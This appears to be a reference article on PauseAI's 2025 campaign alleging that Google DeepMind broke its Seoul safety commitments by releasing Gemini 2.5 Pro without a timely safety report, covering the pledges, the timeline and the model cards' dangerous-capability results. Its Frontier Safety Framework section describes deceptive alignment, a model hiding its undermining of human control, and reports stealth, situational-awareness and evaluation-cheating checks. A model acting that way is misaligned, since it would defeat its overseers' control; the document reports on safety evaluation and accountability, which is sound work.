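# PauseAI's 2025 campaign accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul safety commitments

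## The Seoul commitments, Google DeepMind and PauseAI before March 2025

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, to the public without publishing a safety report on it. PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, said this broke the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google had signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 30 June 2025 the group protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models. On 29 August it published a letter in which about 60 UK parliamentarians made the same accusation. A DeepMind spokesperson rejected the accusation in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul.

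### Frontier models and outside testing

The Seoul pledges apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A developer that releases such a model usually publishes a model card, a document describing the model's design, performance, limits and safety tests. Some companies call this document a system card, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, use both names for the one Google had not published.

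Developers run many of the tests in a model card themselves. External testing is safety testing by people outside the developer, such as a specialist firm, academics or a government institute. In a report on its AI safety practices, Google (2025) described how this worked for an earlier model, Gemini 1.5. Outside groups, including subject experts and a government body, designed their own methods. Some worked on the tests full time and others for one or two days a week. Some tried by hand to provoke bad behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming, and wrote up what they found, while others built automated tests that produced figures. They reported their results to Google's staff and governance groups, so the public learns who the testers were and what they found only if Google or the testers publish this information.

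The outside tester at the centre of this dispute is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. In February 2025, the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave the institute its present name and a tighter focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute tests leading models before and after release, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It belonged to the government's technology department during the 2025 dispute and has since moved to the Cabinet Office.

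UK AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies to give it access to their models. It does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to give it access to models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

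In May 2024 the institute declined to say publicly which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that worked with it to test their most advanced models. Google has also said that the institute had access to some of its most capable models. Outsiders cannot tell from these general statements whether the institute tested a particular Gemini model before its public release.

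### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Google and DeepMind share one entry, "Google / Google DeepMind". Tom Lue, DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, welcomed the pledges, saying they would help establish best practice among leading developers. More companies joined later, and officials added them to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025.

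The pledges are voluntary. No law backs them, nobody has the job of checking whether companies keep them, and the text includes no penalty for breaking them. PauseAI accepts this in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing for the 2025 letter, which describes the pledges as "not enforced in any jurisdiction".

Some supporters expected legislation to follow. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, said on the day of the announcement that the pledges would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

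AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, has an unnumbered opening and eight numbered paragraphs. In paragraphs I to V, the companies promise to assess their models' risks, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, say what they will do if a model reaches one, and keep improving their ability to do this. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph VI covers internal governance, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to what it finds.

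PauseAI's briefing relies on paragraphs I and VIII. Nolan and Kahn also draw on paragraph VII and on the opening, where the companies commit to eight "current best practices". These include internal and external red-teaming, and a commitment to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This last practice is the closest the Seoul text comes to requiring a model card, but the companies did not specify the report's form or timing.

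In paragraph I the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system". This promise is firm but covers only the assessment itself; paragraph VII deals with publication. The wording on outside testing is softer. Risk assessments "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent third parties and home governments. A company with no outside results could argue that none were appropriate. According to Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, an Islington Tribune report on the coming protest in June 2025, PauseAI said that the companies had committed to letting independent bodies test models before release. Paragraph I contains no such commitment. The red-teaming pledge in the opening is closer to PauseAI's description, but it does not mention timing.

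In Paragraph VII, the companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI, unless disclosure would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information, to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They named no one to judge this, so in practice each company decides for itself. Companies "should still share" withheld information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) says Google promised "full transparency", which overstates a pledge with so wide an exception.

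The companies define a home government as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London. The British government and UK AISI therefore have no claim as a home government to information about Gemini, although either could count as one of the other trusted actors.

In paragraph VIII the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. Their examples of outsiders are governments, academics, civil society and members of the public. The words "if at all" mean that a company can keep this promise without using outside testers, provided it says so. The examples include governments in general, not only home governments, so the promise covers the role of UK AISI. The exception for risk and commercial secrets applies to paragraphs I to VI,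 so on a literal reading a company cannot use it to avoid explaining who its outside testers are. However, the companies did not say how detailed the explanation must be, or whether they owe it to the public or only to governments and other interested parties.

The commitments also say that, because the science is developing, the companies' approaches to meeting them "may evolve in the future", and that a company will publish updates explaining any change and the reasons for it. A developer could use this clause to justify changing, for example, the timing of its safety reports, but it would have to announce the change and defend it.

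The Seoul commitments do not define "deployment". A company may offer a model first to its own staff, then to selected testers, then to any member of the public under a label such as "experimental" or "preview", and only later as a finished product. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, so the later deployment begins, the later they can do the assessment. Google has described its "gradual approach to deployment" as testing a product internally, then releasing it to trusted outside testers, then opening it to a small portion of its users. By that description, deployment has started by the time some ordinary users have access. However, Google was explaining how it manages risk, not how it interprets the Seoul commitments.

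The commitments also set no deadline for reporting on a model. The only date they give is the French summit, by which the companies had to publish their safety frameworks. A company that released a model in March and reported on it in June would break no express time limit, and a critic who objected would have to base the objection on the promise's purpose.

The commitments also do not make clear which duties apply to each model separately. Paragraph I refers to "that model or system", which suggests a new assessment for each model or system. Paragraph VIII refers to a company's "models and systems" in general, so a company might try to satisfy it with a single standing account of how it works with outsiders. PauseAI reads paragraph VIII as a duty Google owed for Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular.

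### The White House and Hiroshima pledges

Google had made similar promises before Seoul, some of them more specific. On 21 July 2023 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) recorded. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The eight best practices in the opening of the Seoul text closely follow the headings of those commitments, in the same order, but leave out the explanations beneath them. Under the heading on public reporting, the companies had promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where disclosure was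 responsible), significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

The White House pledge is therefore clearer than the Seoul one on two points. It commits the companies to a report for each significant release, and it applies to a "public release", a phrase that fits an experimental model open to anyone more easily than "deployment" does. Neither pledge sets a deadline, but the companies justified the White House reports by saying that users "should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. A report published long after people start using a system serves that purpose badly.

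The pledge covers only models that are more powerful overall than any already on the market. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly" met this condition. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The other earlier pledge came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of AI talks among the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers. The first is to use both internal and independent external testing, in particular before deploying a system or putting it on the market. The third is to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". The code is voluntary guidance for organisations to follow "in line with a risk-based approach", and it too sets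 no deadline for a report. PauseAI says Google appears to have violated both the White House and the Hiroshima pledges "at least in spirit" with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a weaker charge than the one it makes about Seoul.

PauseAI says that Google signed the Hiroshima code in 2025, while Fortune gives October 2023. The G7 leaders issued the code on 30 October 2023, the date on the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2023). That day, Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted that no list of signatories had come out yet. Inflection AI's statement from the same day, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, mentions support from "a group of leading AI companies" but does not name Google.

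Google declared its own support in *How we're partnering with the industry, governments and civil society*. The post refers to UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in February 2025, so Google very probably wrote it before then.

In February 2025 the OECD, an international body of mostly rich countries, launched a system for companies to report on how they apply the code (OECD, 2025). Google was one of 13 companies that had already pledged to complete the first round, and it filed its report on 22 April. PauseAI may have taken its date from this. Fortune's date of October 2023 is the better of the two, though it is certain only as the date of the code itself, and Google describes what it did as "support".

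### Google DeepMind and PauseAI

Google signed the Seoul commitments, but PauseAI directed its campaign at Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind as an independent company in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The division develops the Gemini models, and its spokespeople have spoken for Google about the models' safety testing. It is based in King's Cross, central London, within reach of British campaigners and a short journey from Parliament.

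Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe. In its briefing for the parliamentarians, PauseAI focuses on two dangers that it expects to grow as AI improves. The first is that AI able to do any job a person can do on a computer would concentrate wealth and power, and living standards could fall once the economy needed few skilled workers. The second is that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, leading to human extinction. On the risk of extinction, PauseAI cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of AI causing it at 10% or more.

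PauseAI does not claim that the models of 2025 could cause destruction on that scale. It argues that if companies can ignore safety promises while the risks are fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to such promises when the risks are grave and competition is fiercer.

Joseph Miller directs PauseAI UK, the British branch. Foot traces its street protests to a "two-man demo" in King's Cross in 2023, which only the Islington Tribune covered. For the campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the group set aside the moratorium as an immediate demand and asked Google to keep its existing promises by publishing timely reports on the safety tests it runs before deployment.

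## Gemini 2.5 Pro is released without a safety report, March and April 2025

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), announced it in *Gemini 2.5*, calling it Google's "most intelligent AI model" and writing that it led common tests of mathematics, science and coding. It had also entered LMArena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer, in first place. It scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by subject experts, which Google said was the best result for a model working without tools. These claims made it hard for Google to argue that the model fell outside pledges about frontier models.

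The announcement covered performance, access and future pricing. It did not mention safety testing, and Google published no model card alongside it.

At first the model was available only to Gemini Advanced subscribers, who paid $20 a month and used it in the Gemini app, and to developers, who used it in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models and building on them. Developers paid nothing but could send only 25 requests a day through Google's programming interface, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025).

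On 29 March Google opened the model to free users of the Gemini app. Tom's Guide's *Gemini 2.5 Pro is now free to all users in surprise move* quotes the company's post, which said the team was "sprinting" and wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". Google confirmed the change in its monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in March*. Although Google had earlier described a gradual approach to deployment, it extended access from paying subscribers to every user of the app in four days.

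### The first criticism

Complaints about the missing report began within days. *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, a late-March blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, collected several. Thomas Woodside and Peter Wildeford, who both work on AI policy, pointed out that Google had not published safety reports for its recent models, while OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed ones. Wildeford thought the omission set a bad norm but did no harm yet. Woodside thought it was already a concern, because Anthropic had reported that its model improved results on biology tests by a factor of 2.1, against a limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. If Google used a similar limit, Gemini 2.5, which was stronger than Anthropic's model, might already have passed it, and nobody outside the company would know.

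Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, asked whether the release was a "straightforward violation of Seoul Commitments". In Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, published on about 28 March, Hashim called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Hashim focused on the White House pledge and quoted the Seoul promises as similar commitments. Hashim argued that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can enforce good practice only if the companies publish what they do. Without a model card, nobody could tell whether Google had run any safety tests, let alone what the results were. Google DeepMind had not replied to Hashim's request for comment by publication.

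Mowshowitz was more charitable about Google's motives. The company shared little about its products in general, so he thought its silence on safety looked like "operational incompetence" rather than an attempt to hide something. He still objected to the missing report, and noted that Google had given the "experimental" model a "rather widespread release".

### Google's explanations

Google first responded on 2 April, when a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline of the affair, quotes this explanation.

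The two answers are consistent. Google was saying that it had already tested the model and would publish the results at a later stage of the release. On this view, a product's label determines when the public learns about its risks, however many people are already using it. The Seoul commitments are worded loosely enough to allow this argument, but it is harder to reconcile with the White House pledge.

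On 4 April, the day after Doshi's explanation appeared, Google began selling access to the model as a "public preview", so the "experimental" label no longer covered everyone who used it. Paying developers could send up to 2,000 requests a minute with no daily limit, which SiliconANGLE judged enough for commercial applications with many users. Google said in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the free experimental version would remain available. The two versions were probably the same model. Simon Willison listed their technical names in *Gemini 2.5 Pro pricing*, and they differed only in the abbreviations for "preview" and "experimental" and ended in the same date, 03-25. PauseAI also describes the versions as essentially the same.

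PauseAI's timeline puts the start of the preview on 16 April, the day Google published the first model card. The preview actually began on 4 April, which is worse for Google because it means the company sold the model as a preview, rather than as "experimental", for 12 days without a model card.

### The accusation in Fortune

By 9 April, a week after promising that a report was on its way, Google had still not published one. That day Nolan and Kahn made the case against Google in Fortune in more detail than Hashim had. They wrote that by not publishing the report, Google had broken promises it made at the White House, through the G7 and in Seoul.

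Fortune also asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro, like earlier Gemini models, to UK AISI or its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. Hashim had not raised this question. The spokesperson's statement did not address it and referred only to "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's later technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes assurance evaluations as tests by a group separate from the model's developers, and lists testing by independent outside groups as a further step. The statement to Fortune therefore gave no sign that anyone outside Google had tested the model.

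Nolan and Kahn concluded that Google was "potentially in violation" of paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in risk assessment. Their caution was reasonable, because Google's failure to answer a reporter is weak evidence that it would never give an explanation, and paragraph VIII sets no deadline for one. Google's technical report later mentioned "a government body" among its testers, without naming it. In August, Google told Time that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

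PauseAI based its case on this reporting. Its timeline cites TechCrunch and Fortune, but changes Fortune's "potentially in violation" to a claim that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII. Journalists and policy specialists had already made the accusation, and named the Seoul commitments, before PauseAI organised its protest.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, was one of two academic and policy experts who criticised Google in the Fortune article. Bankston found it "particularly disappointing" that leading developers' safety reports lagged behind their releases, because the companies had volunteered to produce them. If the companies could not keep even their most basic promises on safety and transparency, Bankston argued, they were releasing models too quickly, and lawmakers would need to impose clear requirements.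 Bankston's quoted comments refer to the White House and G7 pledges. The journalists themselves made the article's argument about Seoul.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticized AI companies for releasing systems before investigating and fixing their problems. Makers of cars and planes do not rush a product to market and look into its safety afterwards, Wachter said. Wachter thought competition to be first and fastest was lowering standards across the industry.

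Even if Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and had only the paperwork left to publish, nobody could check how thorough the tests had been without a report. Later research found a serious weakness in the early versions. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), outside researchers measured how often AI models try to persuade people on harmful topics, including the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released on 25 March, 6 May and 17 June. The June version made far fewer attempts on extreme topics than the earlier ones, with a drop of about 50 percentage points on physical violence. The researchers attributed the improvement partly to their own work. By then the public had used the earlier versions for nearly three months, much as Wachter had described. The study does not show whether Google had looked for this problem before March.

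### The reception of the first model card

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon".

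Bankston called the document "meager" in posts on X and said that it told "a troubling story of a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" (quoted in Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Bankston noted that the document lacked important results, such as whether testers had tricked the model into giving instructions for biological weapons.

Bankston suggested two reasons for the gaps. Google might have released its most powerful model before finishing the safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

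The evidence favours a version of the policy explanation. Google had said on 2 April that it tested the model before release, and both Doshi's comments and the timetable in the model card tie publication to the stage of a release. But these are Google's own statements, and outsiders could check little of this from a six-page document. The policy explanation also doesn't reflect very well on Google. By mid-April Google had yet to declare the product finished, but every user of the Gemini app could already try the model, and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

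Bankston also worried that the plan to report once per model family might miss new dangers. Developers often fine-tune a model, giving it extra training for a particular use such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted version can behave very differently from the original. The separate reports on dangerous capabilities could fill some of this gap, depending on which versions Google chose to cover.

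A Google spokesperson told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments. Kahn and Nolan's article doesn't include any argument from Google about what the pledges required or how the company had met them.

### How other developers compared

Google was not the only developer whose safety reports came late or contained little that year.

| Model | Public release in 2025 | Safety report |
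|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February, to Pro subscribers | 25 February |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February, as a "research preview" | 27 February |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as "experimental" | 16 April |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April | By 9 April |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April, to developers | None at release |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | At release |
| xAI Grok 4 | July | None by 17 July |

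The nearest parallel is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing deep research* (2025) and published the *Deep research System Card* (2025) 23 days later, a day longer than Google took. Like Google, OpenAI said it had done its safety testing before the launch. Some differences favoured OpenAI. It had launched the tool only to Pro subscribers, and it ran further tests before extending access. Its card also described testing by outsiders and rated risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons. Hashim criticised OpenAI for this delay too, but had received some information about the testing on request.

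GPT-4.5 is the best evidence against Google's "experimental" explanation. OpenAI also gave this model a provisional label, "research preview", but dated its system card 27 February, the day it released the model (OpenAI, 2025). A developer could therefore release an unfinished product and report on its safety at the same time.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, recorded that OpenAI's new model outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding tests. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for it, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. Google could not have used this defence for a model it was advertising as the best available. OpenAI released some safety results only when it later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, after developers had already been using it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*,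 the model did worse than o3 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, and had a safety report for it within days. The report was about as short as Google's, and safety experts criticised it for the same reason. It did name the dangers Meta had paid most attention to. The extract reproduced by ConductAtlas lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, child safety and cyberattacks.

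Anthropic published much more in its model card for Claude 4, which came out in May. The card ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on the most severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It shows how much a leading developer could disclose that spring, although page counts are a crude measure and Google was still promising a longer report.

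Google's delay was therefore close to OpenAI's for Deep Research, and its first card was about as thin as Meta's. Google's case stood out because of the model involved, as Hashim could think of no more significant one that a company had released without any safety information. Later that year, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, went further than Google. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had released its latest model with no system card, although Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI.

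## What Google's safety documents said, April to June 2025

Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, an expanded version on 28 April and an update on 9 May. The technical report on the whole model family followed on 17 June, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists as the model's general availability date. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities first appeared in the 28 April version, 34 days after the public began using the model.

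| Document | Days after release | Length | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, 16 April | 22 | Cover and 7 pages | None | Not mentioned |
| Expanded card, 28 April | 34 | 17 pages | Results for the March version | Mentioned, not named |
| Updated card, 9 May | 45 | Cover and 17 pages | Some corrected results for March, new cyber results for the May version | Mentioned, not named; no findings |
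| Technical report, 17 June | 84 | 38 pages before the references | Results for versions up to June | A section of findings; no names |

### The card of 16 April and its revisions

Fortune reported that the first card was six pages long, and TIME reported eight. Google's file has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last of which contains only the end of a list of safety measures. TIME evidently counted every page, while Fortune's figure fits a count that leaves out the cover and the last page.

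The card's safety section fills roughly a page and a half. Google listed the kinds of checks it had done, including human and automated red-teaming, assurance evaluations, and a review by DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal body that decides on releases. It gave figures for only five automated tests, all about everyday behaviour, such as how often the model broke Google's content rules and how preachy its refusals sounded. Evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the tests for dangerous capabilities, appear as one item in the list. Google gave no scores for them and did not say whether the model had come near a dangerous level. The card does not mention outside testers.

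In the first model card, Google had promised a report on dangerous capabilities. It published the results 12 days later in the model card instead of a separate report. By 9 May, Google had removed its promise of further regular reports from the card's introduction and wrote only that it might update its model cards "from time-to-time".

The figures for everyday behaviour also changed from one document to the next. In April Google reported that the March version of the model broke its rules on text 3.6% less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on images 4.2% less often. In May it changed those figures for the same version to 7.0% and 0.8%. Google said it had improved its tests, so the new results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. In June it reported in *Gemini 2.5* that the finished model broke the rules on images 1.8% more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Staff who checked the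 flagged answers by hand found that nearly all were false alarms or minor. Google had also trained the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, which it said could affect the automated scores. Because the tests kept changing, the published figures do not show whether the model became safer between March and June.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates the first version of the FSF to 17 May 2024, four days before the company signed the Seoul commitments. The second version, dated 4 February 2025, was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. It covers four kinds of risk:

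- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- machine learning research, where AI could speed up the development of more AI;
- deceptive alignment, where a model works against human control while hiding that it is doing so.

By the time of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google had added harmful manipulation to the list and was treating misalignment as an exploratory topic.

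For each kind of risk, Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The May card gives verdicts on seven of them. A model reaches the weapons level if it can give someone with few resources enough help to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Of the two levels for AI research, one is for a model that can fully automate AI development at a competitive cost, and the other is for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The two deceptive alignment levels are for a model so capable of stealth, and so aware of its own situation, that Google cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The higher of these applies even when people monitor what the model writes, including its working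 notes.

The remaining two concern cyberattacks. A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for instance by automating them. It reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it can help human attackers carry out high-impact attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure, with a tenth or less of the money or other resources they would need using the AI tools of 2024.

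No test can measure such consequences directly, so Google gives the model tasks that require some of the relevant skills and compares the scores with an alert threshold set "significantly below" the CCL. A model that crosses the threshold has not reached the CCL, but Google then has to prepare a response, which in this case meant testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

Google's alert thresholds are internal, and it did not publish the one for Cyber Uplift Level 1. In June it disclosed that the threshold for research is an average score across a set of tasks and is above human performance, but it did not give the score. Readers can therefore see how Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the tests, but not how close it came to an alert threshold or how far it passed one. Google chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached a CCL.

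### One alert, for cyberattacks

Google concluded in both May and June that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the CCLs. The model had passed one alert threshold, for Cyber Uplift Level 1.

The alert is based on a new set of tests. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the framework behind them on 2 April, a week after the model's release, and described it as covering every phase of a cyberattack. The set contains 48 challenges, supplied by an outside vendor, that test four skills: gathering information on a target, writing attack software, using existing tools, and avoiding detection. In each challenge, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google rated a challenge easy if a college student could be expected to solve it, medium if a graduate student could, and hard if an experienced security professional could.

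| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March (Experimental 03-25) | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 21 of 48 |
| May (Preview 05-06) | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 22 of 48 |
| June report (up to 06-05) | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 27 of 48 |

The March and May versions did about equally well. The scores in the June report are higher at every level, and the model solved half of the challenges meant for experienced professionals, which Google called a "surprisingly high aptitude". Part of the rise may come from the way Google ran the tests. It counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once, so more attempts tend to produce a higher score. The model had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge for the June figures, but Google did not publish the number for the March and May runs in the model card. The hard category is also small,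 and the whole change there comes from two challenges.

An older set of hacking tests showed almost no change. The March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones, and the June figures were 74, 11 and 1. By June Google considered the easy and medium challenges too easy, and the hard ones too difficult, to show much about the model's progress. The tests also relate only to Cyber Autonomy Level 1. A model that fails them cannot carry out whole attacks alone, but it might still save a human attacker a great deal of work.

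Google's verdict on Cyber Uplift Level 1 stayed the same while the scores rose. In the May card Google wrote that the model "still struggles with most of our hard challenges", and in June it changed "most" to "many". Neither document specifies the score needed to reach the CCL, so outsiders cannot judge whether six out of 12 hard challenges was well short of it. Google thought revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model that reached the CCL.

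Google's planned response remained vague. In May Google said it was "putting in place a response plan" of more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards, and it repeated that phrase on 17 June. It did test more often, repeating some of the cyber tests on the May version of the model. It did not describe the new safeguards or say when they would be ready, although people could use the model throughout.

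### The other results

To test the model's research ability, Google used RE-Bench, a public set of tasks in which a model has to improve a piece of machine learning work that would take a human specialist several hours. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they require internet access. On 9 May it corrected the main result to an average of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good human-written solution. The text a few pages later still put the model's average at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", apparently left over from before the correction. In June Google instead reported the model's best attempts, which scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert-written solutions and beat the experts on two tasks.

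This was a much stronger result than the May text suggested, but it still did not trigger an alert. Google had set the threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. That is a fair reason, because real research projects last months and depend on knowledge built up along the way. Google was less sure whether the model could speed up AI research without fully automating it. It had no dedicated test for this and answered "likely no".

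In the weapons tests, the model gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Google found some of the answers "potentially actionable", but the model did not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon. In the tests for deceptive alignment, it solved two of five challenges on stealth and two of 11 on situational awareness, which Google judged too few to reach either CCL.

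Google also did what it called spot checks of whether the tests had worked. Staff, helped by AI, read samples of what the model had done, looking for technical faults and cheating. They found no cheating and no errors that they thought would invalidate the results.

The detail Google eventually published compares well with that of its competitors. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared developers' reports and gave Google's reporting on cyberattacks a "high level of detail" rating, the same as Anthropic's. It noted that Google had published figures and made one set of tests available for others to run. The model card available in May contained a good deal of information about the model's abilities, but none of it was available in the first weeks after the release, when the public was already trying the model.

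### The argument for testing at intervals

Google does not run every dangerous-capability test on every model. Google explained in the May card that it sets each alert threshold low enough that, if a model stays below it, the company can assume no model it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. This assumption depends on capabilities not leaping suddenly from well below the threshold to above the CCL. Google therefore tests at regular intervals, and also when it sees an exceptional jump in capability.

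Google uses this argument twice in the card, once for the version it released in May. Google did not repeat the weapons, research and deception tests on that version because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas. This reasoning is sound, since the two versions came out six weeks apart and had similar scores on most general tests, with the main improvement in coding. Google did run new tests for cyberattacks, where the March version had set off the alert and the forecast no longer held.

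More important to the dispute, Google also wrote that its Gemini 2.0 results had made it confident that the next generation would probably not reach any CCL. If that confidence was justified, then even before testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company had some grounds for thinking it was safe to release.

The forecast was correct, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a CCL. The cyber alert is consistent with a working buffer, as it came before the model reached the dangerous level. But the margin can shrink quickly. For the forecast to apply, Gemini 2.0 must have been below the threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, yet one generation later Google thought a model might reach the CCL itself within months.

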